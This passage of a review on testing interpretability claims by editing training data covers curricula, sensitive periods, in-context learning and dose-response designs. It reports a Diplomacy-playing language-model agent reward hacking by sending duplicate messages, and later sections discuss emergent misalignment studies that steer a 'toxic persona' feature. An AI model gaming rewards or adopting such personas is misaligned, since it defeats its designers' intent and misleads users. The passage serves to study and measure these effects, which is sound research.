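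The reply had shown that grids survive small changes in bump width, from 11 to 13 cm. Schaeffer and colleagues had tested 8 to 20 cm, and in the rejoinder they still found grids highly sensitive to width after enlarging their networks from 1,024 to 4,096 units to match the reply. They also examined new code from the other group that produced square lattices from Gaussian bumps. When they reduced dropout (randomly silencing units during training) or changed the learning rate, the lattices disappeared, although the networks could still track position.

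The strongest evidence comes from changing the task and the code separately. Grid cells disappear when researchers change the code but keep the task. They can still appear without the task, since Schaeffer and colleagues point out that Sorscher's group had already obtained grid-like units from simple networks that received no velocity and only had to reproduce the code. Path integration is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for grid-like units in these networks. The small share of the 11,000 networks with grid cells is weaker evidence because it depends on which settings the researchers chose to try.

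Path integration may still explain why the lattices of real grid cells in the same group share an orientation. In their review *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, Dorrell and Whittington (2026) note that networks that only have to represent position produce two orientations 30 degrees apart, and that adding path integration aligns them. They do not think that sensitivity to parameters is fatal, since the brain could use the right ones. They are more troubled by the inhibitory surround, because simple Gaussian bumps fit real place cells better. They conclude that path integration explains grid cells in combination with an accurate code for position and biological limits such as non-negative activity.

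Ablation can also test whether a network that has grid cells uses them to navigate. Schøyen, Pettersen and colleagues (2023), in *Coherently remapping toroidal cells but not Grid cells*, removed units from a trained network and found that path integration depended not on the grid cells but on another set of units, most of which looked like bands. The model in *Learning place cells and remapping by decoding the cognitive map* path integrates without grid cells. These results count against both the use claim and the learning claim for artificial networks. However, Dorrell and Whittington cite animal experiments in which disrupting grid cells while sparing other spatial cells impaired path integration. The networks may therefore path integrate differently from the brain.

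### Agents built on language models

Language models also learn by reinforcement learning, sometimes from several sources of reward, any of which might teach an unintended habit. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that they had trained to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate and fight over territory. They compared two training runs, only one of which improved the model's play, using records of 6,400 games in total.

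They analysed the records with a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large set. The activations came from a separate model, Gemma 3, as it processed the text of the games, so the features describe what the Diplomacy agent wrote and did but cannot show what was happening inside it.

They were still useful for noticing changes in behaviour. A feature related to the command for ending a phase of the game differed between the two runs from the sixth batch of training onward, three batches before their rewards diverged. Other features showed that the agent in the successful run had begun to send duplicate messages. Each message in a movement phase earned 0.02 points, so this was reward hacking, in which an agent earns reward in a way its designers did not intend. The agent had also begun to write duplicate diary entries,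 which earned nothing.

Yan and colleagues tested their findings only at inference, without further training. They took ten behaviours they had identified from the features, such as building coalitions, and described them in the instructions to an untrained Qwen3 model. Its average score rose from 38.20 to 43.65. They describe ten games with the added instructions and ten without, but their reported p-value of 0.006 matches twenty of each. If the spreads they give are standard deviations, ten of each would give a p-value of about 0.05. The test also combined all ten behaviours, so it cannot show which ones helped. Better play by an untrained model also does not show what caused the trained model's habits. Yan and colleagues did not use features to intervene during training, which they leave to future work.

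A training edit could test why the agent wrote duplicate diary entries. Yan and colleagues suggest that the habit spread from messages, where duplicates were rewarded, to diary entries, where they were not. They could remove the reward for messages and train again from the same starting model. If both kinds of duplicate disappeared, the message reward would be the likely cause. If duplicate diary entries remained, the agent might have become repetitive as training went on. Removing a different small reward would provide a matched control, and recording Qwen3's own activations would show whether the two habits share an internal feature. Yan and colleagues put the overall cost of training at about $30,000, so repeating the comparison over several seeds would be expensive.

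## Changing the order and timing of training experience

Deleting text from a training set changes both what a model can learn and when it learns it. A curriculum edit changes only the order or timing of the training experience and keeps the total as constant as possible. It can therefore test claims about development, such as "structure A must form before ability B". Suppose two models train on the same examples, but one gets the material for A too late and never acquires B, while the other gets it earlier and does. Missing material cannot explain the first model's failure.

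### Sensitive periods

The idea comes from biology. In the 1960s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found that covering one of a kitten's eyes early in life permanently impaired vision in that eye. Covering an eye later does much less harm. Biologists call this vulnerable window a critical or sensitive period, and usually attribute its end to biochemical changes that make the brain less able to rewire itself.

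In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks* (2017), Achille, Rovere and Soatto looked for the same effect in image classifiers, which have no biochemistry. They imitated a cataract by shrinking 32 × 32 images to 8 × 8 and enlarging them again, which destroys fine detail. Each network trained on blurred images for a set number of epochs and then on clean images for 160 more. The control network trained only on clean images, for 160 epochs, so every network had the same amount of clean training.

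If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the network never fully recovered, and its final error was up to three times the control's. The researchers then fixed the blur's length at 40 epochs and varied when it began. The network was most sensitive at around epoch 30, while it was still improving quickly, and blur introduced much later had little or no effect.

Achille and colleagues tested whether the falling learning rate was a simpler explanation for the sensitive period. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. In the original experiment it fell by 3% per epoch, so by epoch 60 it was 16% of its starting value, and clean images introduced at that point changed the weights less. When the researchers repeated the experiment with a constant learning rate, the sensitive period lasted longer but did not disappear.

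Networks recovered fully from two other early deficits, upside-down images and shuffled labels. Early training on random noise did lasting harm, but less than early training on blurred images did. Lost training time alone can't explain the harm from blur, because a network learns nothing about images from noise. A network trained on blurred images apparently learns to ignore fine detail.

### Fisher information

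To find out what changes inside the network, Achille and colleagues measured how sensitive its output is to its weights. The Fisher information matrix is

$$F = \mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_w(y\mid x)}\left[\nabla_w \log p_w(y\mid x)\;\nabla_w \log p_w(y\mid x)^\top\right],$$

where $p_w(y\mid x)$ is the probability that a network with weights $w$ gives to label $y$ for image $x$. A small change $\delta w$ alters the output probabilities roughly in proportion to $\delta w^\top F\,\delta w$. The full matrix is too large to compute, so the researchers used its trace, the sum of the diagonal entries.

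In ordinary training, the trace rose steeply, then fell while accuracy kept rising slowly. Its curve closely matched that of sensitivity to blur. The researchers conclude that a network forms strong connections early and then loses the ability to redistribute them.

The match is only a correlation, and part of the fall in Fisher information comes from the network becoming more confident. For a classifier with two labels and one weight, the Fisher information is $x^2p(1-p)$, where $x$ is the input and $p$ is the probability of one label. It drops from $0.25x^2$ to about $0.01x^2$ as the classifier goes from complete uncertainty to 99% confidence, whether or not the weight could still change.

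Comparing layers gives better evidence because it depends less on overall confidence. The middle layers normally held most of the information, but after 100 epochs of blur the top layers did, and this remained true on clean images. When the blur ended earlier, the layers partly reorganised. Early experience changed both the network's score and which layers it relied on.

### Sensitive periods without nonlinearity

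*Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (Kleinman, Achille and Soatto, 2023) reports similar effects in networks that only multiply matrices. Such networks have no units that can get stuck, and the researchers trained them at a constant learning rate. In one experiment, the input reached the output through two parallel pathways, like two eyes, and the researchers temporarily blocked learning in one of them.

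A simplified version shows why depth matters. Suppose pathways $a$ and $b$ must together produce a feature of strength 1. Each has $D$ layers of equal strength, $q_a$ or $q_b$, and so contributes $q_a^D$ or $q_b^D$. Training changes $q_a$ at a rate proportional to

$$q_a^{D-1}\left(1 - q_a^D - q_b^D\right),$$

and $q_b$ likewise. Both start at 0.1, and $q_a$ grows to 0.2 while $b$ is blocked. After the block ends, a different quantity stays constant at each depth, and that quantity determines how the pathways finish.

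| Layers | What stays constant | Final share of the feature in pathway $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $q_a - q_b$ | 45% |
| 2 | $q_a / q_b$ | 20% |
| 3 | $1/q_b - 1/q_a$ | 0.5% |

In a deep network, a pathway with a head start grows faster, and once it has learned the feature, no error is left to train the other pathway.

In simulations of four-layer networks, blocking one pathway early in training left every feature in the open pathway. A block midway through training affected only the features the network had not yet learned, and a late block had almost no effect. When Kleinman and colleagues also prevented the open pathway from learning one feature, the blocked pathway later learned only that feature. An animal experiment in the 1970s had a similar result. The network computed the same final function in all the unlesioned simulations, so an accuracy test would not have detected the change.

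Blocking updates in a pathway is training-time suppression, since the data stay the same. In their second experiment, the researchers changed the data. They first trained networks on a matrix with a complicated underlying pattern, then had them fill in the missing entries of a matrix with a simpler one. Long enough training on the complicated matrix permanently impaired deep networks but not single-layer ones. The harm disappeared when the researchers supplied more entries, which left fewer wrong ways to fit them.

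These results show that neither biochemistry nor a falling learning rate is necessary for a sensitive period. They do not prove that competition explains the results with blurred images or kittens. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) points out that the two-pathway effect depends on an artificial defect in one half of the network, which the other half compensates for. Not all networks have sensitive periods, either. *Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Exhibit the Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition?* (Koga, Kando and Miyao, 2025) found no clear sign of one in speech models, which tended to distinguish the sounds of a second language better when they started learning it later.

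### In-context learning that fades

The length of training can also determine which mechanism a researcher finds. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) gave a 12-layer transformer eight images of handwritten characters with their labels, then asked for the label of a ninth. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so the model could either copy the label from the context or memorise it in its weights. To tell the two strategies apart, they randomly replaced the labels with 0 and 1 when testing the model, which made memorised labels useless.

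Accuracy on this test rose, then declined over tens of millions of steps, while the training loss kept falling. An earlier study with the same settings had stopped after 500,000 steps, before accuracy peaked, and in-context learning had appeared permanent. Making the model deeper did not reliably prevent the decline. Training on more character classes slowed it, and a moderate penalty on large weights seemed to prevent it for the length of the training runs. The researchers used two seeds per setting and did not test large language models.

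In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) examined how another strategy replaced in-context learning in a two-layer model whose context held two labelled characters. The new strategy was a hybrid in which the model had memorized the query character's label, found that label anywhere in the context, and copied it. When the researchers swapped the two labels in the context, the model's answers matched the context early in training and the memorized labels later.

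The second-layer induction heads hardly changed during the switch, but the first-layer heads went from attending to the previous token to attending to their own position. Putting the final second layer into earlier checkpoints reproduced those checkpoints' behaviour at nearly every stage. The content claim "this is an induction head" can therefore become false while the head's own weights stay almost the same, because its input changes.

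The two strategies compete for the first layer but share the second. To test whether sharing helps, Singh and colleagues trained a model on data that only in-context learning could solve. The model plateaued for a long time, although in-context learning had emerged quickly when both strategies were possible. When they instead took the second layer from a finished hybrid model and kept it fixed during training, the model learned quickly.

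That second layer might have helped because of the in-context learning that came before the hybrid. The researchers therefore trained another model on data that only the hybrid strategy could solve. Its second layer also helped, but only if they took it after roughly 10 to 32 million sequences. In a separate experiment, they switched models from hybrid-only data to data that allowed both strategies. In-context learning appeared temporarily in models switched early but never in those switched late, so in this setting it has to emerge before the hybrid is complete. The models switched late had also trained for longer on hybrid-only data, so the experiment varied the amount of that training as well as the timing of the switch.

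The researchers summarised the interaction in a small model that extends the three-part account of induction heads from their 2024 clamping study:

$$L = \left(\lVert a^*b^*c^* - abc\rVert^2 + \mu\right)\lVert d^*b^*c^* - dbc\rVert^2 + \alpha\lVert ad\rVert^2.$$

Here $b$ and $c$ are the shared parts, $a$ belongs to in-context learning, $d$ belongs to the hybrid, and starred quantities are their targets. The last term makes $a$ and $d$ compete. The constant $\mu$ gives in-context learning a small disadvantage, which keeps the loss above zero until the hybrid forms. If $\mu$ is zero, whichever strategy forms first can stay.

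In-context learning has to match two different drawings of a character, which may be why it does slightly worse in the end. The researchers tested this explanation by making the drawing in the context identical to the query during training. In-context learning then persisted in the small model and showed no sign of decline in a 12-layer one. This is good evidence for the explanation, because it correctly predicted the effect of a data change that the researchers had not yet tried.

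### Testing whether one step must come first

An induction head needs a record of the previous token to match against, so text that exercises both recording and matching might be most useful early in training. In *What Should Data Teach?*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in a 160-million-parameter language model. They selected text using the influence scores of Chen, Luo and Pan, then presented the same examples in three orders. The table gives perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better.

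| Order | All text | Code | Web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both steps, then matching | 7.669 | 4.043 | 41.42 |
| Interleaved | 7.687 | 4.056 | 41.37 |
| Matching, then both steps | 7.702 | 4.070 | 41.28 |

The predicted order did best overall and worst on web text. The orders differed by at most 0.7%, and each was run only once. In another comparison, with a larger model, the gain from a curriculum varied between 1.0% and 1.6% across three starting points, so chance could account for much of the difference in the table. At most, the result suggests that the predicted order helps, not that it is necessary, since the model trained in reverse order did almost as well.

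Chen, Cheng and colleagues also trained two 1.5-billion-parameter models on the same 100 billion tokens, but for one of them they moved the selected text to the first 1.2 billion tokens. That model finished with 0.4% lower perplexity than the other. But it trained on most of the selected text while the learning rate was near its peak, at almost twice the average for the run, so the improvement could come from the higher learning rate as well as from the early formation of a circuit.

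The order of training data can matter without changing the stages of a model's development. *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) found that shuffling a curriculum's examples removed part of its benefit, so the benefit came partly from their order and not only from the selection of good text. But *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that models trained on differently ordered data go through the same sequence of phases. Timing made little difference when Chen, Luo and Pan replaced repetitive text with similar text from other stages of training. In BERT, however, the timing of a penalty on syntactic attention mattered a good deal.

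### A trace of training order

Training order can affect a model's activations even when it makes no visible difference to behaviour. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model at a constant learning rate on six sets of questions about famous people, one set after another. They divided 16,000 people among the sets and replaced the names with random aliases so that the model could not recognise anyone from earlier training.

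They then asked a new question about each alias and averaged the activations for each set. In a suitable two-dimensional projection, the six averages lay almost on a straight line in the order of training. A linear probe could tell people in the first set from people in the last with over 90% accuracy, including people not used to train it. When the researchers mixed all six sets from the start, accuracy was at chance (50%).

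The direction mainly tracks how recently the model trained on something. Repeating an old set moved its average to the recent end, and training on a set for 15 epochs instead of 5 moved the average further that way. But recency does not explain everything, because the probe still scored about 63% after 30 more epochs on all six sets mixed together. Matching the sets on activation size or on the model's confidence mostly did not remove the signal. After further fine-tuning, the model could report with 80% accuracy which of two stages an unfamiliar alias came from, but nobody has shown that models use this information unprompted.

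This complicates any comparison of a model before and after it learns something. Suppose a researcher fine-tunes a model on harmless text, then on harmful text, and finds a direction that separates the two topics. The direction may partly separate old from new. If $c$ is the difference due to content and $r$ the difference due to recency, the researcher measures

$$d_{\text{harmful last}} = c + r.$$

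Training a second model in the reverse order gives

$$d_{\text{harmful first}} = c - r.$$

Half the sum of the two measurements is $c$, and half the difference is $r$. This assumes that the two effects add and that directions in the two models are comparable. The second assumption is more plausible if both models start from the same trained model. Mixing the two kinds of text at the end would not be enough, because the trace lasted so long. Krasheninnikov and colleagues studied only fine-tuning, so it is unclear how strong the trace is in models trained from scratch.

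### What else changes when an example moves

Moving an example changes the learning rate at which the model trains on it, the examples that follow it, and the time available to forget it. A network with one weight shows how these interact. Let the loss on example $z_t$ be $\tfrac12(w-z_t)^2$ and the learning rate at that step be $\eta_t$. Then each step gives

$$w_{t+1} = (1-\eta_t)\,w_t + \eta_t z_t,$$

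and the share of example $t$ in the final weight after $T$ steps is

$$\eta_t\prod_{s=t+1}^{T}(1-\eta_s).$$

The first factor is how strongly the weight responds to the example, and the product is how much of that response survives later training. With four steps, the shares are:

| Learning rates | Example 1 | Example 2 | Example 3 | Example 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 throughout | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
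| 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.10 |

At a constant rate the last position is best for an important example. With a falling rate it is the worst.

*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) reports the same reversal in language models. The researchers trained models on web text and then on a further stretch containing a fixed amount of mathematical text. They either saved all the mathematics for the end of this stretch or introduced it earlier, mixed with web text. Mixing gave the lower final loss on mathematics when the learning rate fell throughout the stretch, but saving the mathematics for the end gave the lower loss when the rate was constant. The reversal held in all the main settings of the study, which included more than 250 runs. A researcher who tried only one learning-rate schedule could have concluded that the model needs mathematics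 early or that it needs it late, depending on the schedule.

A smaller test in the *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) supports the same conclusion. Adding more curated text in the last 10% of training gave the best score when the learning rate had stayed high until then, but slightly lowered the score when the rate had been falling gradually.

*Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) measures retention by computing the final model's loss on each batch it trained on. A low loss means the model has retained that batch well. According to the paper, the curve of loss against training position depends mainly on the optimiser settings and not on which data occupy each position, so an experimenter could use it to choose two positions with similar retention.

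### A crossover design

In a medical crossover trial, patients receive the same treatments in different orders. The equivalent for training uses three blocks of equal length. Block A contains material for the supposed prerequisite, block B contains material for the later ability, and block N contains neutral text. All runs start from the same checkpoint, train on two of the blocks, and finish with the same stretch of mixed data. The researcher then tests the later ability.

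| First block | Second block | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | B | 70 |
| B | A | 60 |
| A | N | 45 |
| N | A | 48 |
| N | B | 58 |
| B | N | 50 |

Training on A first seems to be worth 10 points. But B is worth 8 points more in second place even when A is absent, and A is worth 3 points less in first place when B is absent. Subtracting these position effects leaves

$$(70-60) - (45-48) - (58-50) = 5.$$

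Only 5 of the 10 points depend on how A and B interact. The subtraction assumes that position effects are additive, and this assumption fails if scores are near their maximum.

Those 5 points could mean that A prepares the model for B, or that training on A afterwards makes the model forget B. Comparing B-then-A with B-then-N, where N is neutral text, helps separate the two. If B-then-A scored lower, A would probably be overwriting B. Here it scores 10 points higher, so preparation is the more likely explanation.

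The researcher then repeats all six runs with a second learning-rate schedule. One schedule keeps the rate constant, so both positions get the same rate, and the other lowers it as in normal training. If the 5 points appear under both schedules, the learning rate is unlikely to explain them. If they appear only when the rate falls, the supposed prerequisite may be material that the model needs to be trained on at a high rate. With three seeds, this comes to 36 runs, which is practical for small models or short fine-tuning.

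To support a claim about structure, the researcher also has to measure the structure in every run. If the ability depends on the structure, it should appear only after the structure does, whichever block came first. If a model trained on B first catches up during the final mixed stretch without forming the structure, the claim is wrong, even if the original order helped.

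## Dose-response experiments with a planted cause

Most experiments so far compared an edited model with an unedited one. In a dose-response experiment, the researcher plants a known cause in the training data at several doses, including zero, and trains a new model at each dose. The dose is the measured strength of the edit, such as a count or a fraction. If an interpretability measure tracks the planted cause's effect on the model, the measure and the behaviour should rise together.

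### What a curve adds

A two-group comparison gives only one difference, while a dose-response curve can also reveal a threshold below which the edit has no effect, a saturation point above which a larger dose adds nothing, or a reversal, where small and large doses have opposite effects. The earlier experiments on training levels in CoinRun, weights of 0 to 4 on repeated tokens, and the selectivity penalty all tested several doses. Comparing no selectivity penalty with a strong one, for instance, would have missed the benefit of a mild one.

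A smooth curve still doesn't prove that the internal structure mediates the behaviour, meaning that the planted cause works through it. Let $D$ be the dose, $M$ the measure of the structure and $B$ the behaviour, with

$$M = cD, \qquad B = aD + bM = (a + bc)D.$$

Plotting behaviour against dose measures only the sum $a + bc$. With $c = 1$, a network where the whole effect passes through the structure ($a=0$, $b=1$) and one where none does ($a=1$, $b=0$) produce identical curves for both $M$ and $B$. To tell them apart, the researcher has to hold $M$ fixed and vary the dose again. The slope is then $a$, which is 0 in the first network and 1 in the second.

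Olsson and colleagues similarly concede that although induction heads and in-context learning appear together during training, another mechanism could form at the same time and contribute to both.

### Captions on photographs

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, planted a cause to test their own method, which measures how much a concept matters to an image classifier. The user supplies example images of the concept, such as stripes, and some random images. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets by their activations in one layer, and the direction $v$ that points from random images towards the concept is the concept activation vector. For an image $x$ with activations $f(x)$, the sensitivity of class $k$ to the concept is

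$$S(x) = \nabla h_k(f(x)) \cdot v,$$

where $h_k$ is the logit of the class. The concept score is the share of the class's images for which $S(x)$ is positive. If moving the activations towards "striped" would raise the zebra logit in 80 of 100 zebra photographs, the score is 0.8. Because a random set of images also yields some direction, the researchers repeated the procedure, typically 500 times with different random images, and kept only concepts with consistent scores.

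The test used photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written on them. Four networks were trained, each with a different probability that a random word had replaced the correct caption. With no replacement, a network could classify every training image from the caption alone.

Kim and colleagues knew how reliable the captions were, but a network need not use a reliable cue. They therefore estimated each network's reliance on the captions by testing it on photographs without them. If accuracy stayed high, the network could recognise the object from the picture. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) likewise separates the true relationships in the data from the features that influence a particular model.

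For cabs, accuracy without captions and the picture's concept score both stayed high at every level of caption reliability. For cucumbers, less reliable captions raised both. Measuring reliance was necessary because the cab networks used the picture more than the caption even when the caption was always right. Anyone who treated the planted dose as the true answer would have marked a correct concept score as wrong.

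Kim and colleagues also showed 50 people saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a classification. Each person saw maps for one network, trained with either fully reliable or fully random captions, and rated how much the network relied on the picture and on the caption. People correctly identified the more important of the two only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and were about as confident when wrong as when right.

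The experiment is a limited validation. High accuracy without captions shows that the network can classify from the picture alone, but it might still follow a caption when one is present. Photographs with deliberately wrong captions would test that. The concept score also doesn't measure the size of an effect, so a concept that raises the logit only slightly in every image scores 1. The comparison with saliency maps was uneven too, because people had to interpret the maps by eye, while the concept scores were already numbers.

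*Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) uses a similar design with eight pairs of simple visual features, such as red and green rectangles, and compares predicted importance with measured causal effects. In the test with empty and filled shapes, the top-ranked concepts were "loops" and "spots", so a method can apparently detect a planted feature under a name the researcher didn't expect.

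### Probes for a useless property

The zero dose is especially informative when testing probes. Researchers often take a probe's success as a sign that the network needs the property for its task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested this assumption by building training data in which the property was useless for the task.

Their networks read two sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. To make tense useless for this task, the researchers kept only pairs whose main verbs were all in the past tense, which left 69,652 of 392,702 training pairs. They made two similar datasets, one with only singular subjects and another with only singular objects. For comparison, they trained networks on equally large random samples of the original data.

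The table shows probe accuracy for recurrent networks that average their activations over the sentence. Guessing would score 50%. Some networks started from pre-trained word vectors, which other researchers had learned from large amounts of text, and others started from random vectors.

| Property | Pre-trained vectors, ordinary data | Pre-trained vectors, property useless | Random vectors, ordinary data | Random vectors, property useless |
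|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% | 63.8% | 63.1% |
| Subject number | 79.5% | 78.8% | 68.5% | 69.1% |
| Object number | 76.1% | 75.5% | 63.9% | 63.8% |

Making tense useless for the task hardly changed probe accuracy. Starting from random word vectors lowered accuracy much more, so most of the information about tense came from the word vectors rather than from training on the task. Some information about tense remained even with random vectors.

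In these datasets the property never varied. To study an irrelevant property that does vary, the researchers trained networks to decide whether two strings of the letters *a* and *b* began with the same letter. They inserted a *c* into some strings in four ways: at random, in a pattern unrelated to the answer, in a pattern that partly predicted the answer, and in a pattern that completely predicted it. A probe detected the *c* well above chance in all four cases. Smaller networks did the task equally well but encoded the *c* less, which suggests that networks keep irrelevant information when they have spare capacity.

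These results weaken content claims that rest on a probe alone. A probe can read tense with 83% accuracy even if the network doesn't use that information and didn't learn it from the task. A better measure is the gain in accuracy over a network trained at zero dose, and for tense that gain is about 0.1 percentage points. Such a small gain doesn't show that the ordinary network doesn't use tense, since it might use information it would have encoded anyway. Ravichander and colleagues suggest that a failed probe can be more informative than a successful one.

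The same caution applies to Jumelet and colleagues' probe for monotonicity, since information that survives a deletion could still be incidental. Like probes, concept activation vectors start with a linear classifier, but they also measure whether moving along the classifier's direction changes the output.

### Burstiness and in-context learning

Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) varied properties of the training data to find out where in-context learning comes from, in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*. They trained transformers on the character-labelling task that Singh, Chan and colleagues later used to study how in-context learning fades. A model could either learn each label in its weights or copy it from the eight labelled examples in the context.

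One dose was the share of "bursty" sequences, in which the character in question appeared three times among the eight examples. Words are bursty in ordinary writing too, since a rare name tends to recur within a few pages. Raising the share of bursty sequences increased in-context learning and reduced learning in the weights.

Increasing the number of characters from 100 to 1,600, with 90% of sequences bursty, had the same two effects. The researchers then rotated and flipped the images, which raised the number of characters to 12,800 and increased in-context learning further. But some characters look the same after rotation or reflection, so identical images could have several labels. In a separate experiment, giving each character several labels also increased in-context learning. The highest dose therefore included some of a second treatment, which makes the last part of the curve harder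 to interpret.

The researchers varied a third dose, how much more common some characters were than others, by giving the character of rank $x$ a frequency proportional to $1/x^{\alpha}$. At $\alpha=0$, all characters were equally common and the models learned only in context. As $\alpha$ increased, in-context learning declined and the models began to memorise the most common characters. At $\alpha=1$, which is close to the distribution of words in natural languages, they did both well. At $\alpha=3$, three characters made up 97% of the data, and even memorisation of the ten most common got worse. An experiment with only $\alpha=0$ and $\alpha=3$ would have missed the one setting where the two kinds of learning coexisted.

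Chan and colleagues measured only behaviour. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) varied a related dose, the share of passages with repeated word pairs, and measured the heads themselves in small language models trained on a billion tokens. At 30%, induction heads did not form. Above that, the prefix-matching score rose more steeply during training as the share increased (rank correlation 0.93, p = 0.002). The point where the rise began did not shift significantly (−0.64, p = 0.12), but with so few doses the test could easily have missed a modest shift.

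A steeper rise reaches any given score sooner, so it fits the finding by Chen, Luo and Pan that extra repetitive text speeds up the formation of induction heads. But "sooner" is ambiguous, because an edit could make a change start earlier or only make it happen faster.

In further experiments, Aoyama and colleagues split repetition into frequency (how often word pairs recur) and reliability (how consistently the same word follows). Whether heads formed depended on which side of a boundary the data fell, and both properties defined that boundary. Dose-response curves that treat repetition as a single variable can therefore differ between corpora with different reliability.

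Theory can sometimes predict the shape of such a curve. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) proves that, in a simplified setting with many irrelevant items in the context, the training signal to the in-context circuit is proportional to burstiness. A different dose can also produce a different circuit, so a measure designed for one circuit could miss what changed at other doses. In *Beyond Induction Heads* (2025), models trained on burstier data tended to skip an early phase in which they memorised pairs in their weights.

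### The task-diversity threshold

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) varied the number of different tasks in a transformer's training data. This number was the dose, and they found a threshold in it that was not visible in an ordinary dose-response curve. Each task was a weight vector $w$. Each prompt contained examples of the linear relationship $y = w\cdot x + \text{noise}$, and the transformer had to predict $y$ for a new $x$.

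Two ideal methods served as reference points. The memoriser assumes that the prompt comes from one of the training tasks and averages those tasks by how well they fit the examples. Ridge regression estimates $w$ from the examples without using the list of training tasks. With one input and noise variance $\sigma^2$, its estimate is

$$\hat w = \frac{\sum xy}{\sum x^2 + \sigma^2}.$$

Suppose the training tasks had slopes of 1 and 3, and the prompt contains noiseless examples with a slope of 5. After enough examples, the memoriser settles on 3, the nearest training slope. With $\sum x^2 = 4$ and $\sigma^2 = 0.25$, ridge regression gives $20/4.25 \approx 4.7$ and gets closer to 5 with more examples.

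Up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the memoriser. As the number of tasks grew, it shifted smoothly towards ridge regression, with no obvious threshold. The researchers then also varied the amount of training data. Below about 16,000 tasks, more data per task moved the transformer away from ridge regression. Above about 33,000, more data moved it closer, even though the memoriser would have had a lower training loss. The threshold is where the effect of extra data reverses. The researchers infer that the smooth shift would become a sharp transition with unlimited data.

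The threshold number of tasks roughly doubled each time the number of inputs doubled, from 8 to 16 to 32, and fell when the researchers penalised large weights more strongly. A smaller transformer had a threshold between about 2,000 and 4,000 tasks. Below that threshold, this model first approached ridge regression and later moved away, so stopping training early would have given a different curve. Raventós and colleagues studied only the transformer's predictions, so their result shows which method it resembles but not which components carry out the calculation.

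### Persona features and incorrect training data

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) studied emergent misalignment in models trained on narrow bad advice, measuring both an internal feature and behaviour at several doses. They used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to find those that became more active in GPT-4o after training on incorrect answers. The most influential was a "toxic persona" feature, which responds strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters.

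To test the toxic persona feature's influence, researchers added its direction to the original model's activations, which made the model give misaligned answers. Subtracting the direction from misaligned models reduced their misalignment. In a separate experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples with different shares of incorrect answers. Misalignment appeared at 25% incorrect answers for health advice and at 75% for computer code. But the feature was already substantially more active at 5%, where the misalignment score was still 0%.

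The feature responded to a smaller dose than behaviour did. But a separate model was trained for each share of incorrect answers, so the result doesn't show that the feature changed earlier than behaviour within one training run.

The lead could also come from how the researchers measured the two. Suppose a model gives a misaligned answer whenever the feature's activation exceeds 3, and activation varies between answers with a standard deviation of 1. If it follows a normal distribution, the rates are:

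| Average activation | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.6% |
| 1.5 | 6.7% |
| 3 | 50% |

A rise from 0 to 0.5 in the feature's average would be easy to detect, but a test with a few dozen answers would usually find no misalignment at either level. The feature would therefore seem to rise before the behaviour does, even though it drives the behaviour at every dose. A feature that responds to incorrect text without affecting behaviour could show the same pattern, so the pattern makes the feature a useful warning sign but doesn't show whether it mediates the behaviour.

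The steering experiments are better evidence for that. They show that the feature's direction can produce and suppress misalignment in finished models, but not that training must work through that direction. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) comes closer to a mediation test. Removing a small set of persona directions from the activations during fine-tuning prevented broad misalignment, and adding them to the original model produced misalignment that grew with the amount added. The result comes from one model, and editing the weights after training did not remove the misalignment.

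The origin of the persona features is less clear. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models and searched a million web documents for text linked to them. The search returned stories about villains and domination, which suggests that the features may come from such text but does not test this by retraining a model.

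*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports an experiment with artificial tasks. The researchers varied the share of pretraining data that showed the misaligned version of the tasks from 32.5% to 100%, then fine-tuned on one task. As that share increased, the spread of misalignment to other areas hardly changed when the fine-tuning task was easy, but rose from about 7% to 15% when it was hard. The experiment had no 0% condition, so it can't show whether misalignment would spread in a model pretrained without the misaligned version.

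Changing the share of incorrect answers also changes anything else that differs between correct and incorrect ones. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, alternated training on risky and safe financial advice. About 40 safe examples seemed to realign the model, and it then resisted a second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid realignment largely disappeared and the second round misaligned the model again. Earlier work had linked certain changes in the fine-tuned weights to misalignment, but these changes did not consistently track behaviour.

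### Count or share

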